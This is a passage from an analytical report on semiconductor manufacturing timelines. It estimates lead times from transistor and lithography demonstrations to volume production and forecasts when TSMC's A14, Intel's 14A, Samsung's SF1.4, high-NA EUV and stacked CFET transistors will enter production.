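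The order of the rows also differs from the order of the work. TSMC published its papers on N2 less than a year before volume production, when it had already done most of the development. AMD announced its tape-out after TSMC was due to begin risk production and said the chip was already running, so AMD must have sent the design off months before. A public announcement gives the latest date by which a stage had happened, so a lead time measured from one will usually be too short.

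The end of the lead time is uncertain too. Apple announced its first N2 chip, the M6, on 25 August 2026, but the computers containing it were not due to ship until 22 September, according to Six Colors' *Apple unveils M6, M5 Ultra chips and updates its desktop Macs* (2026). The iPhone 18 Pro, with a different N2 chip, went on sale four days before that (鉅亨網's *蘋果A20 Pro首發台積電2奈米 封裝與散熱成關鍵* (2026)). A first product can also be a poor sign of volume production. *Apple's M6 marks a transitional step before wider 2nm adoption* (Liu, 2026) reports that industry watchers saw the M6 mainly as a showcase for 2 nm design, with little immediate commercial benefit.

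Apple's launch calendar also affects this date. New iPhones usually go on sale in September, so a foundry could start production a few months earlier or later without changing the first phone's release date.

Revenue leaves less room for generous interpretation than an announcement does. heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble* noted that TSMC's results for the third quarter of 2025 did not list 2 nm. The node brought in 3% of wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 (TSMC (2026)) and 8% in the third (黃 (2026), in *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*). TSMC was therefore already selling N2 wafers in the quarter before Apple's first products went on sale. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes the third-quarter fall in gross margin to rising 2 nm shipments, which suggests that the volumes were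 substantial.

Converting these shares into wafers allows a rough comparison with the roadmap's scale. TSMC's total revenue was $40.2 billion in the second quarter and $46.7 billion in the third. At the rumoured price of $30,000 per wafer, the shares imply at most about 13,000 N2 wafers a month in the second quarter and 42,000 in the third. The true numbers are somewhat lower, because total revenue includes packaging and other services. TSMC probably passed 20,000 wafers a month around the middle of 2026, six to nine months after volume production began. The roadmap's nine to twelve months for a single factory still looks reasonable, since TSMC was increasing production at more than one.

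N2 had not reached 20% of wafer revenue by the third quarter of 2026, so its lead time to that point is longer than any in the table. According to the 2009 ITRS, a new generation usually took up 20% to 30% of the industry's capacity within a year of first production. TSMC's 3 nm processes made up 23% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2025 (TSMC (2025)), almost three years after they entered production, and 33% a year later. Revenue shares also overstate a new node's share of production, because its wafers cost more. New nodes therefore seem to spread more slowly than they used to, although the roadmap's capacity categories were broader than a single node.

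### A pair of events for each forecast

The best start for a lead time depends on the question, but volume production is the best default for the end. Companies usually announce it, it doesn't depend on one customer's launch schedule, and later revenue figures can confirm it. A forecast should also name the company, because "the first 2 nm chip" could come from any of three companies.

| Forecast | Start | End |
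|---|---|---|
| When a new kind of transistor will reach factories | First paper showing the device in the form that makers intend to use | First volume production at any company |
| Whether an announced node will arrive on time | The company's first announcement of the node with a date | The same company's volume production |
| Whether a node already in testing will be late | Risk production | The same company's volume production |
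| When AI processors will benefit from a node | Volume production | First AI processor on that node on sale |
| When a node will make up much of the supply | Volume production | 20% of the foundry's wafer revenue |

For a new transistor, the phrase "in the form that makers intend to use" rules out the 1990 papers and makes 2017 the start for nanosheets. The lead time then ends with Samsung's 3 nm process in 2022, five years later. N2's 8.4 years instead measures how long TSMC waited to adopt the technology. The five-year figure is better for forecasting when the device will be ready, and the 8.4-year figure is better for forecasting when most leading-edge chips will contain it.

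An announced node needs a different starting point because its maker has already chosen the transistor and set a schedule. Research papers then add little to a forecast, and the company's record of meeting its own dates is more useful. For a forecast made in the last year or so before mass production, it is better to count from risk production, though a company can enter risk production on time and still struggle with yield.

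The lead time for AI processors needs its own end event because they have often used older nodes than phones. In the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia's Blackwell processors used a variant of TSMC's 5 nm technology, which had entered volume production in 2020, while Apple's phones were on 3 nm. A forecast of AI computing power would have been years too early here if it assumed that new processors use each node as soon as it enters volume production.

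## How long past nodes took to reach volume production

New transistor structures and lithography tools have taken 4 to 13 years to go from a realistic demonstration to volume production. Whole nodes have taken between a few months and four and a half years to go from a test chip to volume production. The dates come from conference papers and company announcements, and the lead times cover only technologies that reached volume production by December 2026.

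### Transistor structures and EUV

The table gives two starting points for each technology. The first is an early experiment that showed the idea could work. The second is a usable form, which was close to what factories later adopted or, for EUV, a machine that could expose a full-size chip pattern.

| Technology | Early experiment | Usable form | First volume production | Years from experiment | Years from usable form |
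|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-k metal gate | University of Texas, December 1999 | Intel, November 2003 | Intel 45 nm, November 2007 | 7.9 | 4.0 |
| FinFET | Hitachi, December 1989 | University of California, Berkeley, December 1998 | Intel 22 nm, late 2011 | 22 | 13 |
| EUV | NTT, 1986 | ASML, August 2006 | Samsung 7 nm, October 2018 | 32 | 12 |
| Nanosheet | Samsung, December 2003 | IBM, Samsung and GlobalFoundries, June 2017 | Samsung 3 nm, June 2022 | 18.5 | 5.0 |

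The median time to volume production is about 20 years from the early experiment (range 8 to 32) and between 8 and 9 years from the usable form (range 4 to 13). With only four technologies, one debatable date can move the median a lot. For example, counting from September 2002, when Intel announced its own version of the FinFET, would shorten the FinFET's lead time to 9 years and the median from the usable form to 7.

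The wait comes partly from technical difficulty and partly from chipmakers keeping the old transistor for as long as it works, because changing it is risky. *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues* (Gargini, 2023) describes this happening with the insulator under the gate. In 1971 Carver Mead of Caltech calculated that too much current would leak through the insulator once it was about 5 nm thick. Lower voltages and other workarounds let the industry make it thinner than 5 nm, and projections showed the thickness reaching zero only in about 2005. High-k metal gates, which reduced the leakage, went into production two years after that.

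Gargini estimates that university research comes at least ten years before industry needs it, while companies concentrate on the next three to five years. Someone has to build prototypes in between. Sematech, the American industry consortium, declined to prototype the new transistors, and the Belgian research centre imec showed that they were feasible.

A new structure therefore reaches production once it is ready for the factory and the old one has failed. Chipmakers were ready for EUV long before the machines were. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to keep the light in a vacuum and direct it with mirrors instead of lenses. The machine makes the light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, and for years the light was too weak to expose wafers quickly. A factory needed about 250 watts of light to process roughly 125 wafers an hour, and ASML didn't demonstrate that until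 2017.

Nanosheets seem to have reached production quickly, in five years, because most of the work came before 2017. Samsung had described transistors with stacked channels in 2003, and the ITRS roadmap anticipated nanosheets in manufacturing as early as 2013, according to Gargini. Making FinFETs had also given factories experience with gates that wrap around a channel.

### From test chip to node

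For three classes of whole node, the table starts when IBM's research group announced a test chip, which other companies then developed into a manufactured node. The other whole-node rows start when a company first presented a working SRAM chip and end when that company reached volume production.

| Test chip | Date shown | Volume production | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM "7 nm" | July 2015 | TSMC N7, April 2018 | 2.8 |
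| IBM "5 nm" | June 2017 | TSMC N5, April 2020 | 2.9 |
| IBM "2 nm" | May 2021 | TSMC N2, Q4 2025 | 4.5 |
| Intel 45 nm SRAM | January 2006 | November 2007 | 1.8 |
| Intel 32 nm SRAM | September 2007 | Q4 2009 | 2.2 |
| Intel 22 nm SRAM | September 2009 | Q4 2011 | 2.1 |
| TSMC N7 SRAM | February 2017 | April 2018 | 1.2 |
| TSMC N5 SRAM | February 2020 | April 2020 | 0.2 |
| Samsung 3 nm SRAM | February 2021 | June 2022 | 1.4 |
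| TSMC N2 SRAM | February 2025 | Q4 2025 | 0.7 |

The median of all ten lead times is about two years, with a range of 0.2 to 4.5 years. The median is 2.9 years for IBM's chips and 1.4 years for the SRAM chips. Samsung's SF2 entered production a few months before N2, and using it instead would shorten the third lead time to just over four years, but SF2 may be a renamed 3 nm process.

IBM's announcements were a fair guide to when a node name would reach production, but a poor guide to what the node would contain. Its "7 nm" chip used EUV and silicon-germanium channels, while TSMC's N7 had neither. Its "5 nm" chip used nanosheets, while TSMC's N5 uses FinFETs. For its "2 nm" chip, IBM claimed 50 billion transistors on about 150 mm², or 333 million per square millimetre, which is roughly 30% to 40% more than the cell density of TSMC's N2. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, but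 a forecaster who expected "2 nm" production chips to match IBM's density would have been too optimistic.

The lead times in the SRAM rows depend partly on how secretive each company is. Intel showed its chips about two years before volume production to prove that its next node was on schedule. TSMC presented the N5 chip only two months before volume production, when the process was essentially finished. A paper can also come out after production has started. Gargini recalls that in 1983 Intel let him publish a paper on a new kind of wiring only once the company was shipping products that used it. The version that reached high volume used a different material, which the paper did not reveal.

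A new node takes less time to reach volume production than a new transistor structure because most of the uncertainty is gone by the time a company builds a test chip. The company has already chosen its transistor and can buy most of the machines from suppliers. It still has to make hundreds of steps succeed together on every wafer, and a working SRAM chip is evidence that they already do on at least some wafers.

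A node takes much longer to develop than the time between one node and the next. TSMC said in June 2019 that it had begun research on its 2 nm process, about 6.4 years before volume production. If it starts a new node every 2.8 years and each takes 6.4 years, it has about 2.3 nodes in development at once on average (6.4 ÷ 2.8). Adding teams can therefore keep the interval between nodes short even as each node takes longer to develop.

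A company can also save time when it moves a process from the development site to the factory. From 1989, Intel required its factories to adopt each new process without changes, a policy it called "copy exactly". This shortened the cycle by a year, according to Gargini, but it made wafers more expensive because the factories could no longer adjust the process to cut costs.

### TSMC's nodes now come almost three years apart

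TSMC has put four main nodes into production since 2018. The table shows when each entered volume production and when it first appeared in an iPhone. The last column shows how many quarters passed from the start of volume production until the node brought in 20% of TSMC's wafer revenue, according to the company's quarterly results.

| Node | Volume production | Years since previous node | First iPhone | Years since previous node | Quarters to 20% of revenue |
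|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | April 2018 | | September 2018 | | 2 |
| N5 | April 2020 | 2.0 | October 2020 | 2.1 | 2 |
| N3 | December 2022 | 2.7 | September 2023 | 2.9 | 7 |
| N2 | Q4 2025 | 2.9 | September 2026 | 3.0 | more than 3 |

In both sets of dates, the interval between nodes has lengthened by almost a year. Most customers use the N3E version of 3 nm, which entered production in late 2023. If N3E is counted as the 3 nm node, the intervals before and after it are 3.6 years and 2.0 years. The average since N5 is 2.8 years either way.

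In *From the Front Lines*, the market analyst Dan Hutcheson (2013) reviewed TSMC's record up to the 28 nm node and found that ramps were getting faster, even though a similar worry was common at the time. The time between one node reaching 20% of production and the next one doing so had fallen from 12 quarters at 130 nm to 8. If the trend continued, TSMC would soon return to the four-quarter ramp it had achieved at 250 nm. Ramps were speeding up partly because a few large customers, such as Qualcomm and Nvidia, were buying a growing share of the wafers, so a new node filled up as soon as they moved to it.

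Development was also taking longer. Hutcheson assumed that work on a node starts when the previous node's ramp does, and by this measure 28 nm took longer than 65 or 40 nm and as long as 90 nm, which had given the whole industry trouble. He concluded that companies were having to start earlier as development became more expensive. The two findings are compatible because the 20% marks can move closer together even if ramps start further apart, as long as each ramp is steeper. But his measure is only the gap between ramps, so it doesn't establish when engineers started work.

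Ramps slowed after N5. N5 reached 20% of wafer revenue eight quarters after N7 did, the same pace Hutcheson had found, but N3 reached it 15 quarters after N5. N2 had reached only 8% by the third quarter of 2026, eight quarters after N3 passed 20%. Hutcheson measured shares of production rather than revenue, but that difference is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

TSMC's growth explains some of the slowdown. Its revenue was $8.49 billion in the third quarter of 2018 (TSMC, 2018), so a node had to bring in about $1.7 billion that quarter to reach 20% of revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, it had to bring in more than $9 billion. N2 brought in $3.7 billion that quarter, which would have been 44% of the company's revenue eight years earlier.

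### Intel's 10 nm process

Intel's 10 nm process was about four years late, the longest delay of any recent node. Intel's roadmaps of the early 2010s scheduled it for 2015, two years after 14 nm, but 14 nm also ran late. In July 2015, chief executive Brian Krzanich postponed the first 10 nm processors to the second half of 2017.

Intel technically came close to that date by shipping a few 10 nm chips around the end of 2017. The only model buyers could find in 2018 was a low-end laptop processor with its graphics switched off, which suggests that few chips came out without defects. In April 2018 Krzanich postponed volume production again, from late 2018 to 2019. Intel began shipping a full range of laptop processors, called Ice Lake, in mid-2019. Its 10 nm server processors followed only in 2021.

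The main cause was Intel's target of 2.7 times the density of 14 nm in a single step, when a full node traditionally doubled it. As measured by Bohr's formula, density would rise from 37.5 million to 100.8 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than TSMC later achieved with N7.

EUV machines were not ready, so Intel had to print this with 193 nm light. Its finest wires were 36 nm apart, less than half the pitch that one exposure can reach. Krzanich told investors that some features needed four, five or even six patterning steps. Errors build up quickly over that many steps. If a chip has 12 critical layers and each patterning step succeeds on 99% of chips, 89% of chips (0.99^12) survive with one step per layer, but only 62% (0.99^48) survive with four.

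Intel also made several other changes at once. It replaced copper with cobalt in the lowest wires, moved the gate contact directly above the transistor to save space, and removed one of the two dummy gates between cells. Outside analysts blamed some of these changes for the low yields, though Intel mostly talked about the patterning. Making this many changes together also makes it harder for engineers to find which one is causing the defects.

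The problems with 10 nm also delayed Intel's products, because the company had designed its new processor cores for 10 nm and could not easily make them on its older 14 nm process. It sold improved versions of its 14 nm chips for years. TSMC started production on N7, a process of about the same density as Intel's 10 nm, in April 2018 and took the lead from Intel.

### Intel 18A, Samsung's nanosheets and the typical slip

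In July 2021 Intel scheduled 18A for early 2025, and the following year it moved the date up to the second half of 2024. Intel announced risk production in April 2025 and reached volume production late that year. Laptops with the first 18A processor went on general sale in January 2026. Volume production therefore came about nine months later than first planned and more than a year later than the accelerated date. Part of the second delay arises because Intel's 2024 target was for the process to be "manufacturing ready", which is an easier test than volume production.

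In October 2025, Intel told investors that 18A yields were good enough to supply its own products but still too low for a normal profit margin.

Samsung planned in 2019 to mass-produce its first nanosheet process, at 3 nm, in 2021. It announced initial production on June 30, 2022, about a year later than planned but more than three years before any other company announced nanosheet production. Phone buyers gained almost nothing from that lead, because Samsung did not use a 3 nm process for one of its own phone processors until July 2025, and that chip used the second version of the process.

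The next table compares planned and actual dates for eight nodes. Most plans gave only a year or part of a year, so the slip is measured from the middle of the planned period.

| Node | Plan | Planned date | Volume production | Slip in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 10 nm | early 2010s | 2015 | mid-2019 | 4.0 |
| Intel 4 (originally "7 nm") | 2019 | 2021 | September 2023 | 2.2 |
| Samsung 3 nm | 2019 | 2021 | June 2022 | 1.0 |
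| Intel 18A | 2021 | early 2025 | Q4 2025 | 0.8 |
| TSMC N2 | 2022 | 2025 | Q4 2025 | 0.4 |
| TSMC N3 | 2020 | second half of 2022 | December 2022 | 0.2 |
| TSMC N5 | 2018 | early 2020 | April 2020 | 0.2 |
| TSMC N7 | 2016 | first half of 2018 | April 2018 | 0 |

The median delay is about seven months overall, but about two months for TSMC and about a year and a half for Intel and Samsung together. TSMC's last two nodes entered production near the end of the period it had promised, so the end of that period is a better estimate of when its production will start than the middle. N3, for example, entered production on 29 December 2022, two days before the deadline and too late for that year's iPhones.

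TSMC has probably been punctual largely because it is cautious about adding new technology to each node. It introduced N7 without EUV, used EUV on a few layers of a later version, and then relied on it for N5. It also kept the FinFET for N3, while Samsung switched to nanosheets. Intel, by contrast, attempted a larger density gain in one step, with several new techniques and without EUV.

New dates given after a delay can slip as well. In 2015 Krzanich promised 10 nm for late 2017, but volume production began more than a year and a half after that. In 2018 Intel promised it for 2019 and met that date. When it made the 2018 promise, Intel was already selling 10 nm chips and knew what was wrong with them.

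### The N2 ramp in 2026

N2 has progressed faster in its first year than N3 did, by almost every available measure. Wang (2026) reports in *TSMC says 2nm has four times as many tape-outs as 3nm* that by July 2026 customers had taped out four times as many N2 designs as they had 3 nm designs at the same stage. Tape-outs show broad interest but are a poor guide to the number of wafers, because a tape-out can be for a small chip or one that sells badly.

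Estimates of N2 capacity rose during the year. In July, *TSMC’s 2nm Production Is In Full Swing* (Sohail, 2026) relayed a report that one N2 factory had reached 20,000 wafers a month, though the site rated the report only 55% credible. If the report is right, that factory took about eight months from the start of volume production, slightly less than the nine to twelve months in the old ITRS ramp. In August, *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (TechNode, 2026) said all N2 factories together would reach 100,000. By late September, the year-end target was 120,000, up from earlier market estimates of 90,000 to 100,000, according to *AI需求催化台积电加速扩产，2纳米月产能年底冲刺12万片* (董, 2026). The article attributes the increase to Apple, Nvidia, AMD and others raising their bookings by 10% to 20%.

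Those monthly figures come from unnamed industry sources, but TSMC has confirmed the general picture. Its deputy co-chief operating officer, Cliff Hou, said at a company conference earlier in 2026 that five N2 factories, two in Hsinchu and three in Kaohsiung, would increase production at the same time. TSMC had never done this before. Hou expected N2's first-year output to be 45% higher than 3 nm output in 2023.

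TSMC's revenue provides a rough check on Hou's 45% figure. At $30,000 per wafer, N2's revenue in the second and third quarters of 2026 corresponds to at most about 165,000 wafers. N3 contributed 6% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2023 (total revenue was $17.28 billion; TSMC, 2023) and 15% in the fourth. That is about $4 billion for the year, or 200,000 wafers at a rumoured price of $20,000. A 45% increase would be 290,000 wafers. To reach that total, TSMC would have to ship about 41,000 N2 wafers a month in the fourth quarter of 2026, which is roughly its third-quarter rate. Since TSMC expects N2 to keep growing quickly, it will probably beat Hou's figure.

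Shipments of about 41,000 wafers a month are also consistent with a capacity near 100,000, because a leading-edge wafer spends three to four months in the factory. The wafers sold in the third quarter entered production in the spring, when there were fewer machines. Capacity figures therefore exceed the number of wafers customers can buy.

N2 capacity is still much smaller than N3 capacity, which 董 puts at almost 180,000 wafers a month for the end of 2026. TSMC said on its October 2026 earnings call that annual capacity for the N2 family would more than double in 2027. Hou had given an average growth rate of 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, which multiplies capacity by 2.9. If capacity doubles in 2027, it has to grow by only 45% in 2028 to match Hou's figure.

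### Demonstrations that never reached production

The lead times above come only from technologies that succeeded. Many others worked in a laboratory but never reached a leading-edge factory, so they have no lead time and are not in the tables. This survivorship bias makes a new technology's path to production look faster and more certain than it is.

Researchers built the first carbon-nanotube transistors in 1998, the same year as Berkeley's FinFET, but no one sells leading-edge processors made from them. Intel's compound-semiconductor channels of 2007 have not reached production either, though the ITRS expected them to by 2019. Equipment makers built machines for 157 nm lithography, but Intel dropped the technology in 2003 after engineers found that putting water between the lens and the wafer produced finer patterns with 193 nm light.

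Adding these three to the four technologies in the first table raises the median from between 8 and 9 years to 13. Measured from the usable form, the four successes took 4, 5, 12 and 13 years, and the three failures have no end date, so the median of the seven is the fourth value. With five failures instead of three, the median would be "never", because most of the technologies on the list would never have arrived. Nobody has a full list of failed demonstrations, so the true median is unknown, but it must be longer than the median for successes alone.

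Nodes fail less often, but some are cancelled before production. GlobalFoundries worked with IBM on the "7 nm" test chip of 2015 and planned to manufacture its own 7 nm process. It stopped developing that process in August 2018, mainly because it could not justify the investment. Intel scheduled a node called 20A for 2024, as its first with nanosheets and backside power, and cancelled it in September 2024 to concentrate on 18A. Both companies had told customers when to expect the node. Adding these two to the eight nodes in the table of planned dates would leave two of ten without a production date.

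A forecaster can reduce the bias by listing every technology demonstrated in a given period before looking up what became of each. Any technology still in development counts as taking at least the time since its demonstration. Carbon nanotubes, for example, count as taking 28 years or more.

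## Estimating when the next nodes will reach volume production

TSMC plans to start volume production of A14, its next full node, in the second half of 2028. It has started production of its recent nodes on or close to schedule, so this date is more credible than similar dates from Intel or Samsung. Stacked transistors have no production date, so a forecast for them must be based on how long earlier transistor structures took to reach volume production.

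### Where each node stands in December 2026

| Node | State in December 2026 | Maker's date for volume production |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC A16 | development reportedly finished, ramp due around the end of the year | second half of 2026 |
| TSMC A14 | version 0.9 of the design kit is out, risk production due in 2027 | second half of 2028 |
| TSMC A13 | announced in 2026 as a slightly smaller A14 | second half of 2029 |
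| TSMC A12 | announced in 2026 as A14 with backside power | 2029 |
| Intel 14A | prospective customers have early design kits | 2029 |
| Samsung SF1.4 | in development | 2029 (originally 2027) |

A16 has kept to its schedule so far. In October 2025, TSMC was planning it for the second half of 2026, according to Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. In August 2026, *TSMC, 1.6나노 A16 개발·검증 성공⋯4분기 양산 전망* (황, 2026) relayed a Taiwanese newspaper report that TSMC had finished developing and validating the process and would start production in the fourth quarter. IT之家 adds that TSMC is timing the production increase to suit its customers' products and that the first chips should appear about a year later. A forecast of AI computing power should therefore place A16 in late 2027 or 2028.

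Reports differ on how much extra design work A16 requires. 李 reports in *专为AI高性能计算设计，台积电1.6nm级A16工艺目标Q4量产* that TSMC kept the front of the wafer almost the same as in N2P so that customers could reuse their designs. IT之家 says the process needs extra design work that is worthwhile mainly for large, power-hungry chips. If so, A16 could have few users even if it arrives on time.

A13 and A12 depend on A14. TSMC's *An Innovation Pioneer* says A13's design rules are fully compatible with A14's. According to 黃 (2026), in *台積電1.4奈米開放設計 2028量產*, customers can move an A14 design to A13 without changing their design flow, and they gain about 5% in energy efficiency if they also redesign the lowest metal layer and use new cells. Variants like this can arrive quickly. TSMC says in its 2025 annual report that it introduced N3X, a fast version of its 3 nm process, in 2023, qualified it in 2024 and started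 volume production in 2025. A13 and A12 have three years, one more than N3X took.

### A14 as a worked forecast

This forecast is for the start of volume production, as TSMC reports it. The midpoint of the company's planned period is 1 October 2028. TSMC's last four nodes started volume production a median of 0.2 years after the midpoints of their planned periods, which moves the estimate to mid-December. Three other calculations use the history of N2 and earlier nodes.

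| Method | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's date plus its usual slip | 1 October 2028 + 0.2 years | mid-December 2028 |
| N2's time from risk production | second half of 2027 + about 1 year | second half of 2028 |
| N2's time from first announcement | April 2025 + 3.4 years | September 2028 |
| TSMC's average interval since N5 | November 2025 + 2.8 years | September 2028 |

The estimates agree well, but they are not independent, because TSMC presumably had the same history in mind when it chose the date.

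The next step is to adjust for the stage A14 has reached. TSMC announced the process in April 2025 and released version 0.9 of its design kit on 26 November 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *TSMC Opens Its 1.4nm A14 Chip Node for Design*). Shilov takes a 0.9 kit as a sign that a process is generally ready for design and production. The design software is nearly ready too. By 1 October, Synopsys had certified its tools in all 13 categories, Cadence in 12 and Siemens in 5, according to 黃.

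A14 test chips also look good. On its July 2026 earnings call, TSMC reported that A14 was close to 90% on both device performance and 256-megabit SRAM yield. In spring 2024, about a year and a half before N2 entered volume production, TSMC had reported a yield of just over 80% for an N2 memory of the same size. Shilov (2026), in *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update*, also describes A14 as progressing faster than N2 had at this stage.

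A process that yields 90% on a test memory would yield much less on a larger product chip. IT之家 gives A14's SRAM density as 48 megabits per mm², so 256 megabits cover only about 5.3 mm². If defects land at random, a 90% yield on that area means about 2 defects per square centimetre, and only 14% of 100 mm² chips would have none. The share that work is probably higher, because logic tolerates some defects that would ruin dense memory. But for about 80% of such chips to work, TSMC would need to cut defect density to roughly a tenth of that level in the next two years.

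Late November 2028 is a reasonable median. Early progress is a reason to put it before mid-December, but only slightly, because TSMC started volume production of both N3 and N2 near the end of the promised period.

If all four of TSMC's recent nodes count as on time, Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough probability of 5 ÷ 6, or 83%, that A14 starts volume production by the end of 2028. The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to a short record, so four successes out of four don't imply a 100% chance of another. A serious yield problem, an earthquake or a conflict over Taiwan could delay A14 by much more than TSMC's past slips. The 80% range for the start is September 2028 to June 2029, with a 10% chance that it comes earlier and a 10% chance that it comes later.

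If production starts in late 2028, the first phones with A14 chips would probably go on sale in September 2029, since N3 and N2 reached the iPhone in the September after their volume production began.

### Forecasts for the other nodes

Intel's and Samsung's dates need larger corrections. Intel warned in July 2025 that it might pause or cancel 14A if it could not win a large outside customer, and in early 2026 its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, was aiming for volume production in 2029. Samsung has already moved SF1.4 back by two years. Intel 18A was 0.8 years late and Samsung's 3 nm process was a year late, so adding about a year to the middle of 2029 gives an estimate of mid-2030 for both companies.

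Two of the six non-TSMC nodes in the historical record, GlobalFoundries' 7 nm and Intel's 20A, never reached production. But Intel could cancel 20A because 18A was close behind it. Neither Intel nor Samsung has such an easy substitute this time, so a cancellation chance of about 20% seems fairer than a third.

The ranges below assume that the node does reach production.

| Node | Median start of volume production | 80% range | Chance of cancellation |
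|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC A16 | around the end of 2026 | December 2026 to June 2027 | about 1% |
| TSMC A13 | December 2029 | September 2029 to late 2030 | about 5% |
| TSMC A12 | December 2029 | mid-2029 to late 2030 | about 5% |
| Intel 14A | mid-2030 | early 2029 to 2032 | about 20% |
| Samsung SF1.4 | mid-2030 | early 2029 to 2032 | about 20% |

### High-NA EUV

The nodes after A14 may depend on a new lithography machine. The numerical aperture (NA) of a machine measures how wide a cone of light its optics can collect. The finest half-pitch it can print is:

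Half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ NA

The factor k depends on the rest of the printing process. High-NA EUV machines use the same wavelength of light as earlier EUV machines but raise the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55, so their finest lines can be 40% closer together. One exposure can then replace two or more.

High-NA EUV machines cost far more than ordinary EUV machines, and each exposure covers only half the area, about 429 mm² instead of 858 mm². An AI processor the size of Nvidia's H100, at 814 mm², would need two exposures that line up almost perfectly. ASML and TSMC want to solve this by replacing today's 6-inch masks with 12-inch ones. TSMC plans to use high-NA EUV in volume production from 2030, set up a pilot line for the larger masks by 2031 and have the whole system ready by 2033, according to *TSMC, ASML's 2031 photomask target puts High NA EUV suppliers* (Huang, 2026).

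TSMC has delayed using high-NA EUV in production mainly because of its cost. In June 2026, chief executive C. C. Wei told shareholders that the company had bought the machines but would not use them in production yet because they were too expensive (中央社's *魏哲家：台積有買High-NA EUV 暫未量產因成本高* (2026)). On TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, he said that by 2030 the technology would be close to mature and its cost suitable for mass production. He denied that adopting it later than competitors would put TSMC at a disadvantage. Intel plans to use it earlier, on its 14A node.

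Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030* names A10 or A11 as the likely first node to use high-NA. At TSMC's recent pace of 2.8 years per node, a full successor to A14 would arrive in autumn 2031. To start in 2030, TSMC would have to bring out that node sooner or use high-NA in a revised version of an existing node, as it did when it introduced ordinary EUV. Ordinary EUV was also years late, so 2031 is a better median estimate than 2030 for TSMC's first high-NA production, with an 80% range of 2030 to 2034.

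### Stacked transistors, which have no firm date

A complementary field-effect transistor (CFET) stacks the two types of transistor that now sit side by side in every logic cell, so the cell can be much smaller even if the pitches stay the same. It is hard to make because the factory has to etch a very tall stack, connect wires to the lower transistor, and build the upper one without overheating the lower one.

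Intel presented stacked nanosheet transistors in December 2020. In December 2023, TSMC, Intel and Samsung all presented CFETs with gate pitches between 45 and 60 nm, close to the pitch of chips on sale today. 2023 is the best starting point for the estimate because the devices were by then near the size factories would need.

Earlier structures and EUV took 4, 5, 12 and 13 years to go from a usable form to volume production. The median of 8.5 years would put volume production of CFETs in mid-2032. The two shortest lead times would put it in 2027 and 2028, but the leading makers plan to use ordinary nanosheets until at least 2029. Without those two, the median is 12.5 years, which would put it in mid-2036. Two cases are too few to rely on, so CFETs will probably reach volume production between mid-2032 and mid-2036.

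Wei said in July 2026 that TSMC now takes five to seven years to develop a technology such as A14, build the capacity and ramp it up. A CFET process for 2031 would therefore have had to start development between 2024 and 2026. If TSMC uses nanosheets for N2, A14 and one more full node, and keeps to 2.8 years per node, CFETs would follow in mid-2034.

Both calculations are consistent with a median estimate of 2034 for the first volume production of CFETs at any company. The 80% range is 2031 to 2045, with a 10% chance that CFETs arrive later or never. The Belgian research centre imec places CFETs in the early 2030s on its roadmap, while TSMC, Intel and Samsung have not committed to a production date. Imec's date is possible, but research roadmaps tend to show when a technology could be ready rather than when a manufacturer will need it.

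### What could move the dates

Money can speed up the later stages of a node more than the early ones. TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on factories and equipment in 2026, with 70% to 80% of it going to advanced processes. Analysts' forecasts for 2027 average about $75 billion. Spending on this scale lets TSMC prepare A14 factories before the process is finished, which it has already begun to do. It can also help a factory start sooner when the process already works, as when TSMC slightly advanced the start of 3 nm production at its second Arizona plant. But engineers still have to run wafers through hundreds of steps, find the defects and try again.

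Reusing equipment also helps. TSMC is converting 5 nm machines to make 3 nm chips and can shift some capacity between its 7, 5 and 3 nm processes. TSMC will not put high-NA EUV into production before 2030, so A14 can use the kind of lithography machines the company already uses. This removes one of the risks that delayed Intel's 10 nm process.

Demand for AI chips can also slow a new node by tying up equipment and engineers. In July 2026 TSMC foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion, but in October it described the supply of equipment as tight. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that TSMC had nearly 20 factories under construction and still could not meet demand. Some of those factories will make 3 nm chips. ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines, so a shortage of them would affect every leading-edge chipmaker at once.

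TSMC's dominance has a similar effect, because customers have no equally dense process to switch to if A14 is late. TSMC therefore has less reason to hurry than it would with a close rival. Customers may not be in a hurry either. IT之家 reports that most will probably stay on N2P and then move to N2U, a compatible improvement due in 2028, before adopting A14. That would slow the growth of A14 production more than it would delay its start.

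### Signs that A14 is on time or late

| When | Sign that A14 is on time | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | software makers finish certifying the remaining checks on wiring and voltage drops | certification moves well into 2027 |
| 2027 | TSMC releases a final design kit | customers receive major changes to the layout rules |
| Second half of 2027 | risk production starts | TSMC moves it to 2028 |
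| First half of 2028 | TSMC repeats "second half of 2028" | TSMC says "late 2028" or drops the date |
| Late 2028 | TSMC announces volume production | it promises only that A14 is "ready" |
| Mid-2029 | A14 appears in quarterly revenue | TSMC still lists no A14 revenue |

A delay to risk production should change the forecast most. If risk production slips by six months, the median forecast for volume production should also move about six months later, unless TSMC explains how it will catch up.

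TSMC's accounts can later confirm an announcement of volume production. As N2 ramped up in the second quarter of 2026, TSMC's days of inventory rose from 80 to 87 because unfinished wafers accumulated in its factories. A similar rise in early 2029, together with a warning that A14 will reduce profit margins, would suggest that A14 production is growing quickly.

Reports from unnamed sources deserve less weight. TweakTown's *TSMC reportedly begins pilot production of 1.4nm chips on A14 node* (September 2026) relayed a claim that pilot production had begun, with yields above target. The same article puts trial production in 2027, so "pilot production" probably referred to development wafers.

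## Judging forecasts of when shrinking will end

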